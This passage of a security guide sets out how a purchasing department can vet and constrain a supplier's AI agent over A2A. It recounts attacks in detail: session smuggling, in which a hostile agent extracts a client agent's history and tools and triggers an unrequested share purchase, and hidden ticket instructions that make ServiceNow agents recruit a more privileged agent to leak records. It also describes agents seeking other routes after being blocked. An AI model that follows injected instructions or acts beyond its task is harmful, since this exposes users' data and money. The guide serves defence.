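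An operator can close this gap by applying A2A's general authorisation rule to conversations as well as tasks. But the detailed requirements cover only tasks, so a developer could secure every task and still leave conversations unprotected. The researchers analysed the specification, not working products, so only a test can show whether Halden's agent has the weakness. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

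Starting a new conversation for each unrelated enquiry makes it harder for Halden to link the department's questions. It also limits what an intruder would find to one order number and one delivery date, instead of a year of questions.

### Callback addresses and file links

Some tasks take hours, so a client can give the remote agent a callback address to send updates to, instead of repeatedly asking whether they have finished.

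A dishonest client could supply an address inside the remote agent's network, such as the address of an administration page that outsiders can't reach. The agent's server would then request that page from behind the firewall, an attack called server-side request forgery. A2A recommends that agents reject internal addresses, but the A2A Project says the .NET toolkit doesn't check for them.

Halden faces this risk when it accepts callback addresses from customers, as the department would if it let outside agents send tasks to its own agents. The department already faces a similar risk as a client, because Halden's reply can contain a link to a file. If the department's software opens the link automatically, and the link points to an internal address, the software could contact one of the company's own systems. The software should refuse links to internal addresses and accept files only from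 locations the reviewer has approved.

Anyone who discovers the department's callback address could send a false update, such as a new delivery date. The department's software would have to check the sender's credentials and confirm that the update belongs to a task the software created. Ghumare recommends a different secret token for each callback, so that a leaked token doesn't expose the others.

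For delivery dates, the department can leave callbacks off and have its software query Halden every few minutes. The answer arrives slightly later, but the company doesn't have to open an address to outside traffic.

### Data terms and access to the connection

Microsoft advises customers to review all the data they share with outside agents, log it for auditing, and find out how long the provider keeps it and where. Its A2A tool can also send custom headers, which are extra fields sent with a message that may contain login keys. The review should cover these headers because users won't see them in the conversation. The log should record that the software sent a key, but not the key itself.

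For Halden, the written terms should answer these questions:

- Which messages, files and logs does Halden keep, for how long, and in which country?
- Which other companies receive the data?
- May Halden use the questions to train models or to prepare sales offers?
- How can the department have its data deleted?
- How soon will Halden report a security incident?

Halden also shouldn't request more information than it needs. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* advises against including or requesting unnecessarily sensitive data. If Halden's agent requires the buyer's name before giving a delivery date, the reviewer should ask why.

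The department must also control who within the company can use the connection. Microsoft's instructions for connecting to an outside agent include five sample requests for creating a connection, one for each login method, and all five set the field "isSharedToAll" to true and leave the list of individual users empty. Someone who copies a sample without changing that field may make the connection available to more people than the department intended. Microsoft's incoming A2A guide omits the field from its sample, so a reviewer should check the setting on the finished connection.

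Someone in the purchasing department could then attach the Halden connection to the contracts agent, which would let that agent send negotiated prices to a supplier. Only the purchasing agent should have access to the connection.

### The completed review record

The department wants the purchasing agent to ask Halden for delivery dates. It will send the request type, the order number and the factory. The reviewer has tested the agent with two accounts and recorded the results:

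| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Halden runs the agent and has named a responsible manager | Accepted |
| Address | The card lists Halden's own server and a software firm's proxy | Condition 1 |
| Agent card | The signature matches the key that Halden confirmed by telephone; the extended card adds a skill for changing orders | Condition 2 |
| Login | Halden gives the company a service login, without buyers' names | Accepted |
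| Authorisation | One test customer couldn't open the other's tasks but could start a task under its contextId | Condition 3 |
| Callbacks and links | Halden offers callbacks; delivery schedules can arrive as attachments or links | Condition 4 |
| Data terms | Halden keeps messages for 90 days in the EU, gives order numbers to one haulage firm, and won't use the questions for training or sales | Accepted |
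| Hidden parts | Halden described its model, memory and tools, but the reviewer couldn't verify the description | Accepted for these three fields only |

The reviewer approves the connection for six months, on four conditions:

1. The software connects only to Halden's own server.
2. The software offers the purchasing agent only the delivery query, with a description that the department wrote. It blocks the connection if the card changes.
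3. The software starts a new conversation for each enquiry. Halden must stop customers from using one another's contextId within 60 days, and the reviewer will repeat the test.
4. Callbacks stay off, and the software accepts attachments but not links.

The contextId weakness is serious, and the reviewer would have refused the connection if the department had wanted to send contract prices or technical drawings. Since the department sends only these three fields, an intruder who obtained a contextId could learn about one delivery or interfere with the answer to one enquiry. Halden already knows the order and the factory, so it learns little from the messages except that someone is asking. A false date could still disrupt production, so a buyer must confirm any critical delivery by telephone.

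The reviewer would also have refused if Halden hadn't required a login, if one test customer had been able to open the other's tasks, or if nobody at Halden had taken responsibility for the agent.

Some changes would reopen the review before the six months end:

| Change | How the department would learn of it |
|---|---|
| A new card, address or signing key | The software detects the difference and blocks the connection |
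| A new operator, subcontractor, storage location or retention period | Halden must give 30 days' notice |
| A new model, or new tools for Halden's agent | Halden must give notice, but the department can't check |
| A security incident at Halden | Halden must report it within 24 hours |
| Another field to send, or another internal agent that needs the connection | The employee who wants the change must ask the reviewer |

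If Halden misses the 60-day deadline, the department switches off the connection and buyers ask for delivery dates by phone. The approval expires after six months even if nobody reports a change, because Halden could replace the model or add a tool without the department noticing.

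## Limiting what an outside agent can do during a session

The department has approved Halden's agent for six months, but any message from it could still be unsafe. A signed card and a valid login only identify the sender.

A conversation also gives a hostile agent more opportunities than a single document does. It can see how the purchasing agent answers each question and adjust the next one. A request that would look odd at the start may seem natural after three harmless ones. The buyer normally sees only the final reply.

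### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a remote agent inserts extra requests between a client agent's question and the final answer. The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. It got market news over A2A from a research assistant that they had made malicious.

In one demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of seemingly harmless clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers disclosed the user's conversation history, its standing instructions, and which tools it had and what inputs each one accepts.

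In the other demonstration, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. This attack assumes the attacker already knows which tools the financial assistant has, perhaps from an earlier attack of the first kind.

The financial assistant's activity logs recorded everything. In the disclosure test, 17 entries of smuggled exchanges appeared between the original question (entry 10) and the final answer (entry 28). In the share purchase, four extra actions appeared between the question and the answer. The researchers could see these steps because they used a developer's interface. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news.

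Unit 42 reported no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. Nobody appears to have published a replication. But Abdelnabi and colleagues cite reports of related manipulation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents received instructions to delete their own accounts and reveal login keys.

*ConVerse* measures how often a similar threat succeeds. Besides asking for private details, its hostile service providers tried to make assistants cancel appointments, send harmful emails or choose unwanted extras. Gomaa and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5 and 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.

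Unit 42 considers MCP less exposed than A2A because MCP servers usually handle each call separately and don't run a model. But an MCP server can request more input during a call, and its owner can connect it to a model. A reviewer should therefore apply the same limits to any tool that requests follow-up input.

### Agents that recruit one another inside a company

Unit 42 also considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. That is reasonable if the danger is a malicious agent, but a benign agent can also bring in text written by an outsider.

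In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how this could happen in Now Assist, the AI product of the business software company ServiceNow. Now Assist agents can find and call one another when they can't finish a task alone. By default, agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team and are visible to one another.

AppOmni's Aaron Costello created a user who could submit support tickets but not read other people's. He put hidden instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a more powerful agent that could edit records. That agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket.

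The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, here an administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and email the contents of records.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that the behaviour wasn't a bug, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", according to The Hacker News (2025). AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors these agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

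The finding is separate from a flaw that let people without a login impersonate ServiceNow users, and installing the patch for that flaw doesn't change which agents can recruit each other. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

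Passing work between colleagues' agents can also make a harmful request harder to recognise. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a team of agents that encounters an error while shopping online. One agent finds a fake solution on a forum, which involves uploading the user's login session. Each agent summarises the instructions for the next, so the one that uploads the session sees only a routine technical task.

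AppOmni recommends placing agents in separate teams, each limited to one kind of task, and requiring a person to approve tools that change records or send emails. The purchasing department should likewise prevent its purchasing agent from calling the invoice agent. Otherwise, text from Halden could bypass shared memory and reach an agent that makes payments.

### A cap on turns

The simplest limit is a cap on follow-up questions. A cap of two would have ended Unit 42's disclosure test early, but it might not have prevented the share purchase, which took only four actions.

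The cap on turns has to be low to be useful. *PsychoPass* (2026) analysed 7,525 attacks in which one model gradually led another towards a forbidden answer over at most eight turns. About 70% succeeded, and those took 3.3 turns on average. These attacks targeted chat models, not agents, but *ConVerse* shows a similar pattern. Its manipulative requests typically came in the second or third turn, after the agents had begun to cooperate.

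An attacker can also get around the cap by starting again. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave attacking models up to 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker remembered every attempt, while the defending model started afresh each time. Depending on the defender, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 8% to 17% succeeded within 15 attempts. In a smaller test, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those that couldn't won none.

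Memory helped the defenders too, as attacks succeeded 31% of the time when they could remember earlier attempts and 57% when they couldn't. But the department starts a new conversation for each enquiry so that Halden can't easily link the department's questions, which leaves the purchasing agent with no record of what Halden's agent has already tried. The department's software should therefore count follow-up questions across conversations, which doesn't require the model to remember anything.

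A low cap on the number of messages works for checking a delivery date but would break tasks that need a longer discussion. An insurer, for example, may have good reasons to ask ten questions before giving a quote. A cap also doesn't stop a harmful instruction in the first reply.

### A fixed form for replies

The department already sends Halden only fixed fields, and it can accept only fixed fields in reply. A reply to a delivery query needs little more than a date, an order number and a status such as "delayed".

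Abdelnabi and colleagues built a system of this kind for replies written in ordinary language:

1. A model converts the outside agent's message into named fields, such as price per night.
2. A program deletes any field that isn't on the approved list and any value of the wrong type. This step doesn't use a model, so nobody can persuade it to make an exception.
3. The program replaces names with labels. If an attacker gives a hotel a name that contains an instruction, the assistant sees only "hotel_3".

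A travel-planning test measured this form without the part of the system that limits outgoing data. Attacks that tried to make GPT-5 act against the user's wishes succeeded 1% of the time with the form, compared with 55% without it. The success rate of privacy attacks fell from 89% to 21%, because the form also removed the persuasive reasons for sharing private details. In the tests with the first kind of attack, GPT-5 completed 94% of the required parts of the plan with the form and 95% without it.

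These are the best results for any limit in this section, but a form can't verify that the information entered in it is true. If Halden's agent gives a false delivery date, the date passes every check. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that a false offer may even become harder to spot, because the assistant no longer sees the pushy wording around it. With both parts of their system in use, about three-quarters of the remaining attacks on users' wishes succeeded by offering valid products the user didn't need.

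A form also discards useful information that nobody planned for. If Halden's agent warns that a batch of valves is faulty, the form has no field for the warning. The software should therefore show unexpected text and attachments to the buyer on a separate page and keep them out of the purchasing agent's context. A form would offer much less protection for open-ended work, such as writing software together, because most of the content would be free text.

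### No memory or tools while reading a reply

The financial assistant could buy shares because it had its purchasing tool available while reading the research assistant's messages. As in information-flow control, a developer can instead have a separate model without tools or memory read each reply, so that a hidden instruction can't lead directly to a purchase or a search for another supplier's price.

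This makes some tasks slower. The software has to extract Halden's date first, then compare it with the original order in a separate step. A task in which the agent must search its records to answer each question might need several such steps.

The protection fails if the text later reaches a more powerful agent. If the restricted model writes a free-text summary and the purchasing agent reads it with all its tools switched on, an instruction in the summary could have the same effect as one in the original reply. The restricted model should therefore return only fixed fields, and the software should discard the original text before giving the agent its tools back.

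Restricting data without restricting tools helps less. In the travel test, when GPT-5 received only the personal details the task needed but outside messages reached it unchanged, attacks on the user's wishes still succeeded 31% of the time.

### Checking that a request fits the task

Permissions alone don't keep an agent to its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. The financial assistant likewise had permission to buy shares, but the task was a news briefing, which didn't call for buying any.

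Unit 42 proposes recording the user's original task and comparing each request from the remote agent with it. If the conversation moves to an unrelated subject, the software ends the session. Unit 42 doesn't report testing this. The check would probably catch a share purchase during a news briefing, but it could also block a useful suggestion, such as a different valve that Halden could deliver sooner.

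A skilled attacker will keep its requests on topic. The hostile agents in *ConVerse* often described their requests as "standard protocol" and presented harmful actions as ways to improve the plan. If the software checks only whether a request is on topic, it could allow a question about valve stocks during a conversation about a valve delivery. It should instead check whether the task can be completed without the requested information or action.

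A check can also examine what the agent is about to do, regardless of how the request is worded. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the problem can be detected only by tracing where the file's contents came from.

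The team's monitor traces this automatically and compares the result with the user's original restriction. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of tests in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43% to 5%, and agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor needs a clear restriction, and it can't follow data through tools it doesn't record.

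Blocking one request may not stop an agent, because agents often look for another route after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The department can set a much lower limit on blocked requests for an outside agent whose task needs only three fields.

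### Confirmation outside the chat

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided it takes place outside the chat. A manipulated agent that writes its own approval request can describe a purchase as a routine update. The software should pause the agent and show the request on a page or in a phone notification that the model can't change.

The approval page should show the exact action, such as the amount and the recipient, taken from the software's own record. If either changes after the person approves, the approval should lapse. The page should also name the outside agent involved. Lotfi and colleagues point out that when a task passes through several A2A agents, a request for authorisation can appear to come from the user's own agent, and the protocol gives the user no way to check who made it.

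Asking the user for confirmation would have prevented the share purchase if the user had noticed that a news briefing didn't require buying shares. But confirmation delays the work, and an agent that runs overnight has to wait until someone is awake. The greatest weakness of confirmation is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them.

### How often people miss a dangerous request

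Anthropic compared people with its automated check in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Other evidence also suggests that people rarely read such requests. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files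 and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Better information helps, but it takes people longer to read. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
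|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. In an ordinary office nearly all requests are harmless, so people there may well pay less attention than these volunteers did.

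A company should therefore ask for approval rarely and only when the answer matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may have more reasons to change a plan, but the gap suggests that they don't approve everything automatically. The department could require confirmation for payments, changed bank details and any information that Halden wouldn't normally receive. The software can handle routine delivery queries without approval.

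### One delivery query with Halden

The department combines these limits for its connection to Halden. Halden's agent may ask at most two follow-up questions about an order across all conversations. The software answers only questions about the three approved fields, and the purchasing agent never reads Halden's free text.

A buyer asks when order 4471 will reach the northern factory. The software sends Halden's agent the request type, the order number and the factory. Halden's records list the two factories as "site 1" and "site 2", so the agent asks which one is in the north. The question is reasonable, and answering it reveals almost nothing new, because the task already includes the factory and Halden delivers to both addresses. The software finds the site number in the order record and sends "site 1" in the factory field.

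Halden's agent then asks how many valves the site has in stock, saying that Halden normally delivers first to customers who are running low. The software replies that the information isn't available, even though the question is polite, concerns the right product and comes with a plausible reason. Halden doesn't need the stock level to look up an existing delivery date, and the message has no field for it. The software also shows the question on the buyer's order page, marked as text from Halden, so the buyer knows what the supplier wanted.

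Halden's agent returns the date 5 June. The software checks that this is a valid date for an open order and passes it to the purchasing agent, which tells the buyer that the date comes from Halden. Because 5 June is two days after the production deadline, the buyer calls Halden, as the review requires.

If Halden's agent had refused to give a date without the stock level, its next question would have exceeded the cap. The software would have ended the session, and the buyer would have had to ask for the date by phone.

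## Testing, monitoring and cleaning up after the connection is live

Each of the department's controls covers one step, such as saving an entry or sending a message. Someone also has to test whether information can travel from one end of the system to the other, possibly over several sessions and through more than one agent.

### Following a harmless marker

The tester invents a harmless fact that nobody would guess, then follows it through the system. For example, if an agent acted on "Test item T-9 uses packaging code 58", code 58 would appear in its draft orders. The department runs the test on a copy of its system, with test accounts and a stand-in for Halden's agent. Each input gets a different code, so the tester can tell which input let the invented fact through.

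1. Put one marker in through one input, such as an invoice, and let the session end.
2. Search every store for it, including summaries, search indexes, shared folders and logs.
3. Run ordinary tasks in later sessions with different agents and users, one session after another, as Yang and colleagues did.
4. Note which agents and users retrieve the marker.
5. Check whether any answer, draft order or payment uses the code.
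6. Check every message to the stand-in for Halden.
7. Delete the original entry and repeat steps 2 to 6.

The tester writes down the permitted results beforehand:

| Input | Where the marker may end up | What it may change | May it leave the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that a buyer confirms | Purchasing store | Draft orders | Only in an order that a buyer approves |
| Supplier's note in the order database | Protected logs | Nothing | No |
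| Free text from Halden's agent | The buyer's order page | Nothing | No |
| Invoice sent by email | Purchasing store, labelled as the supplier's statement | Answers that name the supplier | No |
| Signed contract | Contracts store | Advice to contract managers | No |

The test also needs a control run without the marker. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen an invented secret before it was deleted with matching agents that had never seen it. If only the first group can state the secret, the answer must come from what remained in memory.

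Testers should split some markers in two and deliver each half in a different session. Microsoft recommends testing whether an attacker can assemble an instruction from pieces this way, and whether an instruction can trigger a tool call long after the agent read it.

### Measuring lost usefulness

A system that blocks everything would pass every marker test, so the plan must also include ordinary tasks with known answers. The tester runs these tasks with the controls on and off, and counts both the wrong answers and the useful entries that the controls withhold.

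*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) shows why both the share of memories dropped and the share of questions affected matter. It tested four memory defences on harmless conversations, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One defence asked the model to judge each retrieved memory and drop any that looked untrustworthy. This defence dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind check of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified removal.

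Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so the study found no measurable harm. The other memories were probably enough to answer most questions. But the test covered only five conversations. A department that measured only accuracy would also have missed that the defence was nearly always wrong when it acted.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the department runs 300 independent trials and no marker goes anywhere it shouldn't. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

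*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the agents make 2,000 exchanges a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 20 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The department would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

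Two common mistakes make the result look better than it is. The first is counting 300 repeats of one identically worded test as 300 independent trials, even though the model will tend to respond the same way each time. The second is applying the 1% bound from all 300 trials to each input. If the trials cover six inputs with 50 trials each, the bound for any one input is about 6%.

### Attackers who adapt

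The calculation also holds only if future exchanges resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can look for a case outside the 300 that the department tried.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison cites, tested 12 defences. Two that rely on special prompts let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but a method that searched for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

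Newer models withstand more prompt injection attempts, but attackers still succeed more often when they can keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it up to 150 queries, and 66% at the highest limit tested.

Controls in ordinary software have done better than defences that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked answers before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the secrets were embedded in advance, which made them easier for a filter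 to recognise than paraphrased information, such as a price.

The department should therefore treat the 1% bound as an estimate for ordinary traffic and accidents. For attacks, it should give a tester time to adapt their attacks, and rely on permissions and fixed fields.

### What to log

Microsoft recommends logging the identity, time, source and provenance whenever a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, and tracking where each memory spreads. The log should also include outgoing messages and blocked entries.

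| Event | What to record, besides the time | What it lets an investigator find |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Entry number, user, agent, source, and the entries the agent had just read | What the new entry came from |
| Read | Every entry the search returned, the user, the agent and the task | Who received a false entry |
| Change | Who made the change, the reason, and the old and new versions | When an entry became false |
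| Delete | Who deleted it, the reason, and any entries derived from it | Which copies remain |
| Block | The entry and the rule that blocked it | False alarms |
| Send | Recipient, fields, and the entries the agent had read | What left the company |

Developers probably leave read events out of logs more often than other events, because there are so many of them. Without read events, the department could see that a false entry existed but not which agents had acted on it.

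### Memory records in Microsoft 365 Copilot

According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant in its office software, records memory updates in the customer's audit log. Security staff can search for a field called MemoryUpdated in Microsoft's Defender and Sentinel monitoring tools, combine it with other data and create alerts. For example, an analyst could look for a memory update shortly after a user opened a file from an unknown sender.

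Microsoft says it aims to trace a memory from the source Copilot read, through what Copilot saved, to the memory's effect on later conversations. MemoryUpdated covers what Copilot saved. The general log of Copilot interactions covers some of the rest. According to Microsoft, that log's fields include the user, the time, the files Copilot accessed, and the versions of the agent and model.

Microsoft states on a support page that memory actions create no entries in Purview, its compliance tool. The two statements may apply to different dates or different logs, so a customer should change a test memory and see what the logs record. This check is worthwhile for any product. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, didn't generate all the administrative events that Microsoft had documented.

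### Detailed logs and personal data

A log detailed enough to account for every memory also contains a lot of information about the people who use the agents. Microsoft acknowledges that companies must balance log retention against the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible.

Logs can also preserve deleted text. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that version 2.2.1 of the memory software mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Deleted text can also remain in index files, unused parts of a database and backups. In the paper's test, a model produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, which meant that much of what a user said was also stored in the model's words.

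One compromise is to log entry numbers instead of text, as Copilot's interaction log does for messages. If someone deletes an entry, the log still shows who read it but not what it contained. However, an investigator may need the old text and can't recover it from the entry number. In August, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was developing a way to keep old versions of Copilot memories for investigations, with release planned for September.

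The department could keep the event log for two years and old versions of entries for 90 days, and let only investigators read the old versions. Copilot's audit logs last 180 days by default, according to Microsoft. With that default, if a false entry lay unused for seven months before an agent acted on it, the record of its creation would be gone.

### Changes that call for a new review

A test result applies only to the system that the tester examined. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, a project for repeating security tests automatically, recommends testing again after changes to prompts, models, tools, memory, data sources, approval steps or integrations. A full review after every edited prompt would be excessive, so the department can run the automatic tests after any change and involve a reviewer when the change affects who can supply, read or send information, or what an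 agent can do.

| Change | How the department notices | What it reviews or tests again |
|---|---|---|
| New skill, agent card, owner or operator | As in the Halden approval | The outside agent's address, skills, login and data terms, and who is responsible for it |
| New model | The log shows a new version, or the operator gives notice | All marker tests and ordinary tasks |
| Wider permission or more users | The administrator's log | Identity checks, and the sensitivity rating of every store involved |
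| New memory software or summary prompt | The internal release record | Storage, labels and deletion |
| New input, such as a shared mailbox | Its owner must register it | A marker test through that input |
| Changed approval step | The internal release record | Every action that the step protects |

Existing products can provide some of these alerts. Microsoft logs when an administrator publishes, updates or removes an agent, or changes its settings. A company still needs someone who receives those alerts and can stop the connection.

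### An incident caused by one false entry

The invented incident below begins with an honest mistake and gets past the department's controls because people approve each step.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A buyer confuses two suppliers and confirms the note "Halden puts orders first, at no charge, if they state when production would stop". The software saves it in the purchasing store as entry A. |
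| 3–20 | The software retrieves A in nine sessions. The agent adds production deadlines to four draft orders for Halden, and buyers approve them. |
| 8 | Another buyer confirms a procedure that the agent suggests: "State the production deadline in the notes on valve orders". This is entry B. |
| 10 | A buyer approves a short version for accounts: "We have agreed priority handling with Halden". This is entry C, in the invoice agent's store. |
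| 14 | Because of B, an order to Halden's main rival also contains a production deadline. |
| 12–20 | Halden treats the deadlines as requests for its paid priority service and adds €180 to each of four invoices. A clerk questions the first charge, but the invoice agent answers from C that the company agreed to priority handling. The clerk approves all four. |
| 22 | During a phone call, a buyer learns that Halden charges for this service. |

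On day 22, nobody knows whether an attacker planted the entry, so the department stops the purchasing and invoice agents from reading or writing memory, and pauses draft orders. Delivery queries can continue because the software fills their three fields from the buyer's request and the order record. Before anyone deletes anything, an administrator copies both stores and the logs as evidence.

**Tracing.** The investigator starts with A and lists the nine sessions that retrieved it, then every entry that the agents wrote in those sessions. The investigator reads these 11 entries and finds that only B and C depend on A, then repeats the search for B and C. Searching the stores for the original wording would have missed both, and B doesn't mention Halden.

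The creation record for A points to the buyer's chat, and the buyer remembers which supplier made the offer. The incident was a mistake, but the investigation would have followed the same steps for an attack.

The department can roll both stores back to day 0, which would also erase three weeks of useful notes, or it can remove only the three bad entries. Removal is the better choice because only three bad entries are known and the log is complete.

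Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, suggest a safe order for this. The first step is to withdraw the false entry and everything derived from it. The next steps are to add the correct fact, rebuild the derived entries that still make sense, and check each one before agents can read it again. Here the correct fact is that Halden charges €180 for priority handling. The department no longer needs B and rewrites C to include the price.

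The department checks every order, payment and message from sessions that retrieved A, B or C. It finds five orders with production deadlines and €720 in charges. A buyer asks Halden for a refund, but Halden may refuse because it provided the service.

**Notification.** The department tells the buyers and clerks which answers were wrong. It asks Halden and the rival to delete the deadlines, but it can't check whether they do, and sales staff at both suppliers may already have read them. Halden's promise to delete its agent's messages after 90 days doesn't cover signed orders. In the next price talks, buyers should assume that both suppliers know when production would have stopped. If the orders had contained personal data, the company would also have had to check whether the law required it to inform a regulator or the people concerned.

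Before the agents get their memory back, the tester sends a marker through a buyer's confirmed note and tries to retrieve A, B and C. The department also begins requiring buyers to attach the document that states a supplier's commercial terms when they confirm those terms.

### Why deleting the first entry isn't enough

If the department had deleted only A, entry B would still have put deadlines into orders and C would still have reassured the clerks. Saleh and colleagues found the same effect in their tests. After they deleted the original record of a secret, a small model still stated it in about two-thirds of cases, because a summary contained it. Agents that had never seen the secret never stated it. In another test, no complete copy of the secret remained, but its parts and a rule for joining them did. Three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

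Agents can still act on a memory entry after it has been marked as revoked. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave memory systems an old policy, marked as revoked, and its replacement. In two set-ups, one with a standard filter switched off, the search returned both policies and ranked the old one first. Agents then took the forbidden action in 43% of trials. A filter that removed revoked entries before the agent read them reduced this to zero.

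The filter stopped working once an agent had acted on the old policy and saved its decision as a new entry, such as Entry B. Nothing marked that entry as revoked, and later agents took the forbidden action in 72% to 83% of runs. When the memory system chose what to keep, it discarded most of these decisions, and the rate was 8% to 13%. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes how a harmful action that nobody penalises can enter memory as a success and encourage similar actions.

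A second agent that reads the same store as the first isn't an independent check. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a reviewing agent chose the forbidden action in 96% of the runs where the first agent had chosen it.

Ordinary memory products don't clean up derived entries automatically. Zhao and colleagues tested six and found that 70% to 94% of the affected entries remained available after the source became invalid. Their method reduced this to zero, but only because it had a complete record of which entry came from which. *Always-On Agents* points out that summaries often destroy that record. The repair also lost a lot of memory. After corrections, the method rebuilt and approved 45% of the repairable derived entries on one benchmark and 33% on another. After deletions, which left no correct fact to build on, the figures were 22% and 5%.

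### Finding the responsible entries without a full record

If the department hadn't recorded what each entry came from, it could replay the harmful task without one memory at a time. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, define a memory's influence as the difference that its removal makes:

influence(*m*) = *h*(*y*) − *h*(*y* without *m*)

Here *y* is what the agent did, and *h* is 1 if that was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. MemAudit combines this score with a second one for memories that contradict similar entries, then removes the most suspicious memories.

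When poisoned entries made up 15–20% of the store, removal cut the attack success rate from 50–83% to 0–10%, while replay alone left it at 28–48%. When they made up about 25%, the method failed, and the success rate stayed at 40–87%. The team suggests rollback or a wider clean-up in that case, because the bad entries support one another. Even two entries can do this. If A and B both tell the agent to include the deadline, removing only A from a replay would change nothing, so the investigator has to remove both.

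Replay works best with a log of retrieved entries. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that testing ten retrieved memories takes ten replays, which is reasonable after an incident but a lot of work to repeat during every task. *LMLineage* (2026) instead records where each sentence came from as the agent works. In a demonstration, an investigator could trace a destructive command back to the web text that caused it, but this doesn't show how often such traces are right.

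### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard is a free program that checks everything an agent writes to or reads from memory. It looks for secrets, unusual sizes, changes to protected entries and signs of prompt injection. OWASP describes it as the reference implementation for ASI06, the memory poisoning entry in its Top 10. It also saves snapshots, so an operator can restore the memory to an earlier state.

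In the project's own test, the program caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Two of the three missed attacks contained access keys slightly longer than the program was written to detect. Because the test included only 15 harmless samples, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%, by the same calculation used for the marker test. At that rate, the program would wrongly flag more than 700 entries in a store of 4,000.

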